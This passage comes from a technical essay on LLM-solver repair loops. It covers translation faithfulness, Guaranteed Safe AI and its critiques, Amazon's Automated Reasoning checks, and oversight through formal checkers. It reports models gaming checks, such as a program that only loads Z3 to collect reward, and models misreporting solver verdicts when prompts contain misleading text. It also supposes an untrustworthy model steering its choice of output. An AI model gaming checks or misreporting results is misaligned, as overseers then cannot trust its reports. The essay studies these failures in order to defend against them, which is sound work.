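Training on the verdict alone produced more solvable translations but fewer faithful ones. A developer who monitored only the planner's success rate would have mistaken this for progress. Of the unfaithful translations, 38 percent had weakened goals.

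It isn't clear why the Judge reduces drift so much, since it learns only from the planner's verdicts. The researchers prove that its scores track correctness if it predicts the verdict accurately and the verdict rarely disagrees with correctness. But a Judge that predicted the verdict perfectly would give every solvable translation a score near 1, whether faithful or not. The trained Judge gave faithful translations an average of 0.76 and unfaithful ones 0.48, so it separated them only because it predicted the verdict badly for the unfaithful ones. Perhaps unfaithful translations resemble ones that fail.

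The paper's figures for the version without the Judge also conflict. One table shows that version solving none of the renamed Blocks World problems, while another shows faithful solutions for 13 percent of them. The size of the Judge's effect therefore needs confirmation.

SAT-RL deals with drift more directly by rewarding equivalence to the true formula. When Sun and Meel removed this reward, the model sometimes submitted a program that only loaded Z3 and printed a message, which earned the 0.1 reward for a working call. The share of equivalent encodings fell from 94.0 to 80.6 percent, and accuracy fell from 97.2 to 91.2 percent. The equivalence reward requires the true formula for every training problem. Sun and Meel had these formulas because the puzzles were generated from them, but most real tasks come only as text.

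Guan and colleagues' reward requires only the correct final answer, which is easier to obtain, but it catches a wrong constraint only if the constraint changes the answer. The program with the reversed constraint in the ORSMT example would have earned the full reward.

Independent audits are another way to correct the training signal. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model makes a series of replacements and the verifier checks only the last pair in its final answer. Correct answers and shortcuts earn the same reward, and only the audits provide a training signal that distinguishes them. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) proposes auditing the submitted program and letting the audit overrule the verifier, which helps only if the audit tests something the verifier doesn't.

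## What acceptance by the checker proves when its specification may be wrong

Someone who uses a DPLL(T) solver doesn't need to know how the search found an assignment, because the theory solver has checked it. The same arrangement could help people oversee a language model whose reasoning they can't inspect. They can rely on an accepted output if they trust the checker, and each rejection comes with a reason that a person can read and dispute. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) applies this argument to program proofs, where a model can propose any invariants and lemmas because the verifier checks every one.

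The checker establishes only that a candidate satisfies the formal specification. Suppose the workshop's manager wanted four hours between the end of task B and the start of task C. The literal q counts from the start of B, so the solver would accept schedules with too short a gap, even though every step of its reasoning would be correct. Similarly, *Neuro-Formal Verification* doesn't present its method as end-to-end verification, because some of the translations into the verifier's language have no proof of their own.

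### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make the most ambitious version of the oversight argument. They want developers of powerful AI systems to provide quantitative safety guarantees, as the builders of aircraft and nuclear power plants must. Testing can find failures but can't show that none remain. Their proposal has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings
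- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or calculates a limit on the probability that it doesn't

The guarantee would hold even if nobody understood how the AI system worked internally. In DPLL(T) terms, the world model corresponds to the theory and the specification to the clauses. The theory of arithmetic is complete enough for a solver to rely on, but no comparable theory exists for a hospital or an economy.

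Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend that effort on identifying specific threats. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that if proofs about physical systems were practical, several examples should exist, since such proofs would already be valuable for drones and DNA synthesis machines. A defender replies in the comments on the essay that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, so it doesn't matter that no procedure can verify every program. That answers the objection from undecidability, but it doesn't show that a world model is accurate.

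*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, argues that the world model can be vague as long as it errs on the side of caution. For instance, a claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true without predicting the exact temperature. While the system runs, a monitor can compare observations with the model and switch to a simpler backup controller when they diverge.

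The guarantee can also cover only a short period, after which the system needs new approval. Dalrymple and colleagues show why this helps. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model also meets it in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 0.1 percent, this lower bound is about 90 percent for 100 steps but only 37 percent for 1,000.

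Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone can build a model cautious enough to be sound and still precise enough to prove anything useful. He adds that a real guarantee would make the monitor pointless, but this objection is weaker, because the guarantee depends on the model, which the monitor tests. He also complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to show that the approach is feasible, and the dangers of general AI to show that it is important.

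The co-author largely accepts the limit on scope. The approach suits electrical grids and supply chains but not chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. This limit matters for repair loops, since most of their tasks start as ordinary language.

### Requirements with more than one reading

When a solver returns a wrong answer to a task stated in words, the translation is the first thing to check. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) reports an audit of answers that satisfied a model's own encoding but violated the reference version of the problem. The audit covered the twelve problems with the most such errors, which accounted for 750 of 837 cases, and every case it examined came from a mistranslation of the text.

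Some texts have no single correct translation. Besides their repair experiment, Hall and Eiers checked 64 dialysis machine requirements for ambiguity. A language model translated each requirement five times, with enough randomness for different readings to appear. As in ORSMT, an SMT solver then searched each pair of translations for a case (here, a machine state) that one allows and the other forbids.

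Twelve of the 64 requirements produced more than one reading. One of them sets an air limit of 0.2 mL for a flow "of 0 to 200 mL/min", and another sets 0.3 mL for "200 to 400 mL/min". The translations disagreed about a flow of exactly 200 mL/min. Given such examples, the model rewrote each of the twelve requirements until all five translations agreed.

But rewriting a requirement so that its translations agree can change its meaning. One original requirement has a pump deliver an anticoagulant "at the set rate or set volume". The rewritten version says "at exactly the set rate", which drops the option of a set volume. The user reviews the result at the end of the procedure and would have to notice the omission. The paper also lists 14 readings for that requirement, but five translations can give at most five, so its counts of readings per requirement need checking. The method also can't detect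 a misreading that all five translations share.

The researchers also introduced one fault at a time into the requirements. For example, they reversed the rule that the machine must disconnect the filter and sound an alarm when the dialysis fluid is too cold. All 64 faulty specifications were free of contradictions, so a consistency check alone would have caught none. Comparing each faulty requirement with the original caught 63, but a designer formalizing a text for the first time has no correct original for comparison.

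A checker can also accept an answer only because the question contradicts the specification. One requirement limits the fluid's conductivity to between 12.5 and 16.0 mS/cm, and another defines what the machine must do when the conductivity is outside that range. As formulas, the first makes the situation in the second impossible, so a question that described a conductivity of 17 mS/cm would contradict the specification. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the solver's test, as Hall and Eiers define it, would accept any answer to that question. Their audit did flag the second requirement as redundant, which gives an engineer a reason to look at it.

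### Translating a rule there and back

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) proposes another test that needs no reference translation. A language model turns a rule into a formula, turns the formula back into words without seeing the original rule, and turns those words into a second formula. An SMT solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, a model compares all four texts, names the first step that changed the meaning and explains the mistake. The system then repairs that step.

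They tested 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. The table gives the percentage of rules whose two formulas agreed, with up to three repairs per rule.

| Rules and translating model | No repair | Starting over | Repair with the model's own diagnosis | Repair with Claude's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7 | 64.7 | 85.3 | same |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61.3 | 84.7 | 82.7 | 90.7 |
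| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3 | 81.8 | 85.7 | same |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 67.1 | 85.5 | 78.9 | 94.7 |

An explanation worked better than starting over only when the diagnosis was good. Claude's small lead on the wildlife rules disappeared in two repeat runs. GPT-5.2 placed the error in the first translation in 83 percent of its diagnoses for traffic rules and 97 percent for wildlife rules. Most of this bias came from a prompt instruction to examine the steps in order and stop at the first error.

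Agreement between the two formulas is weaker evidence than it seems, because the solver never compares either of them with the original rule. If the first formula omits a condition, so will the words produced from it and the second formula. If the two later translations were perfect, every rule would pass, however bad the first translation was. The test can still be informative if rules that are hard to translate the first time tend to be hard to translate again.

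The results fit this limited role. A small language model compared the original rules with the versions translated back into words and found a substantial change of meaning in about 16 percent of the rules that passed and 29 percent of those that failed. One of the researchers also judged 25 of Claude's formulas without seeing the solver's verdicts. Thirteen of the 14 that had passed were faithful, as were eight of the 11 that had failed, and the other four had minor errors. Many failures were therefore false alarms caused by the later translations, though 25 formulas are too few to give precise rates.

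A translation error does less damage if it affects only the feedback. In *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026), a model formalizes the steps of an informal proof so that a program can find the faulty one. A mistranslated step can produce a false criticism or hide a real error, which wastes attempts but can't make the system accept a wrong invariant. In the dialysis and traffic examples, the translation defines what the checker accepts, so no later step catches a translation error.

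### From the solver's verdict to the user's answer

A language model can misreport even a correct result to the user. It can easily reverse the meaning of a verdict, since "unsatisfiable" is the desired result when the solver was looking for a violation, as in program verification. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) tests how reliably five open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters turn such a verdict into a conclusion.

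With neutral prompts, Llama 3.1 8B misreported 4 of 240 verdicts and the other models misreported none. Misreporting became far more common when the prompt contained misleading text from an untrusted source. Models often repeated the solver's verdict correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion, so a program that checked only the quoted verdict would have missed the error. A warning in the prompt reduced misreporting but didn't eliminate it. The study didn't include the strongest commercial models, which may do better.

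For a yes-or-no question, ordinary code can work out the conclusion from the verdict and show it to the user directly. Any program that could reliably detect a false conclusion would have to compute the right one anyway. Using code this way doesn't protect a longer explanation, such as why three requirements conflict, because the verdict alone doesn't determine what the text should say.

Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, point out that a reader can also infer something false from a true conclusion. For example, "some passengers received refunds" is true if all of them did, but most readers will infer that some did not. They suggest using language models to look for such misleading statements, because the models tend to make the same inferences as people.

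### Amazon's automated reasoning checks

Amazon sells a checker of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks, to companies whose chatbots answer questions about refunds, eligibility and other rules. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. A fuller account with the same title, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes the public service.

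The service first divides a company's policy into passages, and a language model translates each one into variables and logical rules. The service then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. Experts can read the rules in structured English, correct them and test them on sample questions. The service translates each policy once, then uses the rules to check many answers.

To check an answer, three language models separately translate it into premises, which are the facts of the case, and a conclusion. By default, all three translations must agree. An SMT solver then compares them with the policy, and the service returns one of these findings:

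| Finding | Meaning | Information returned |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | the conclusion follows | the relevant rules |
| Invalid | the conclusion contradicts the policy and the facts | the relevant rules |
| Satisfiable | the conclusion may be true or false | one scenario for each case |
| Impossible | the facts themselves contradict the policy | the relevant rules |
| TranslationAmbiguous | the translations disagree | two translations and a case that separates them |
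| NoTranslations | the policy's variables can't express the text | the text concerned |

A seventh finding, TooComplex, means the text is too long. The service checks whether the facts contradict the rules before it tests the conclusion, because otherwise it would accept any answer when they do.

In one example, a senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park whose low-season admission is $37.50, and a chatbot answers that the money isn't enough. Paying only in cash, the visitor would owe $35.75 after a 40 percent senior discount, a $10 processing fee and 10 percent tax. The park also sells credits at 60 cents for each dollar of admission. Using them reduces the discount to 25 percent, so admission with the fee comes to $38.125. The visitor can buy $15 of credit for $9 and pay the remaining $23.125 in cash, for a total of about $35.34 with tax. The service therefore returns "Satisfiable", with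 one scenario in which the visitor uses credits and one without. Two Claude models from 2025 had accepted the chatbot's answer.

An and colleagues tested the service on 563 answers about public documents, three times each, using policy translations that no person had corrected. The answer was valid in 1,131 of the 1,689 decisions.

| Method | Valid answers approved (of 1,131) | Other answers approved (of 558) | Approvals that were right (%) |
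|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 94.4 |
| Amazon, one translation | 317 | 27 | 92.2 |
| three language-model judges must agree | 366 | 30 | 92.4 |
| LINC, an earlier system with a theorem prover | 75 | 1 | 98.7 |

Amazon advertises a soundness of more than 99 percent. In the test, the figure was 99.4 percent because ten of all 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals. By this measure, a checker that rejected everything would score 100 percent. About one approval in 18 was wrong, which is more useful to know for someone reading an approved answer. The service also approved only 15 percent of the valid answers. An and colleagues defend this trade-off because a chatbot can revise a rejected answer or pass the question to a person, while a wrong approval can harm a customer. The language-model judges approved more than twice as many valid answers, and their approvals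 were almost as reliable.

On 62 test cases about an airline's refund rules, several hours of correcting the policy by hand raised the share of valid answers approved from 25 to 45.5 percent and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. Only 18 of the cases should have failed, so the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as about 15 percent.

The findings helped the experts locate mistakes. Under the translated policy, passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, but passengers who were denied boarding do. A question about someone denied boarding therefore came back as "Impossible", along with these two rules. The first rule lacked an exception that appeared elsewhere in the document. Other problems needed a decision instead of a better translation. For example, the airline offers refunds for delays of at least five hours but doesn't say whether passengers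 who fly anyway can claim one.

### Passing the check without doing the task

In DPLL(T), anything that passes the check solves the problem, because the clauses and the theory define what counts as a solution. A repair loop's checker usually tests only part of what people want, and a detailed message shows the generator which part. The generator can then fix what the checker measures and neglect the rest, even without any intention to deceive. Ray and Goyal's visible test missed a faulty program in this way, and training on a planner's verdicts can reward translations that are solvable but describe the wrong problem.

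An and colleagues tested five checkers on written answers, including answers to 14 questions that the source documents don't answer. After up to ten rounds of revision with feedback, three of the checkers accepted an answer to all 14. Amazon's checker accepted an answer to only one, but it also accepted less than a quarter of all revised answers. The study doesn't show how many of the 14 each checker would have accepted without feedback, and some of the revised answers may simply have said that the document gives no answer. Still, a high acceptance rate after revision is poor evidence that the answers are right if the same checker guided the revisions.

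Withholding explanations would reduce this risk, but it would also remove the help that made many repairs possible. A designer can instead use two sets of tests. The first returns detailed messages during the repair, and the second determines final acceptance and returns nothing to the model. The second set works only if the model gets few chances to retry after failing it.

A model that can't cheat the checker may still be able to choose among several acceptable outputs, and an untrustworthy model could use that choice for its own purposes. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests accepting a solution only with a proof that it is the only one. The model could then only give that solution or decline to answer. In the workshop, the solver could test for uniqueness by adding a clause that forbids the accepted schedule and searching again. It would find another schedule immediately,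 for example by starting every task an hour later. Most practical tasks have many solutions, so the essay also proposes a weaker rule that limits the model's freedom to choose among them.
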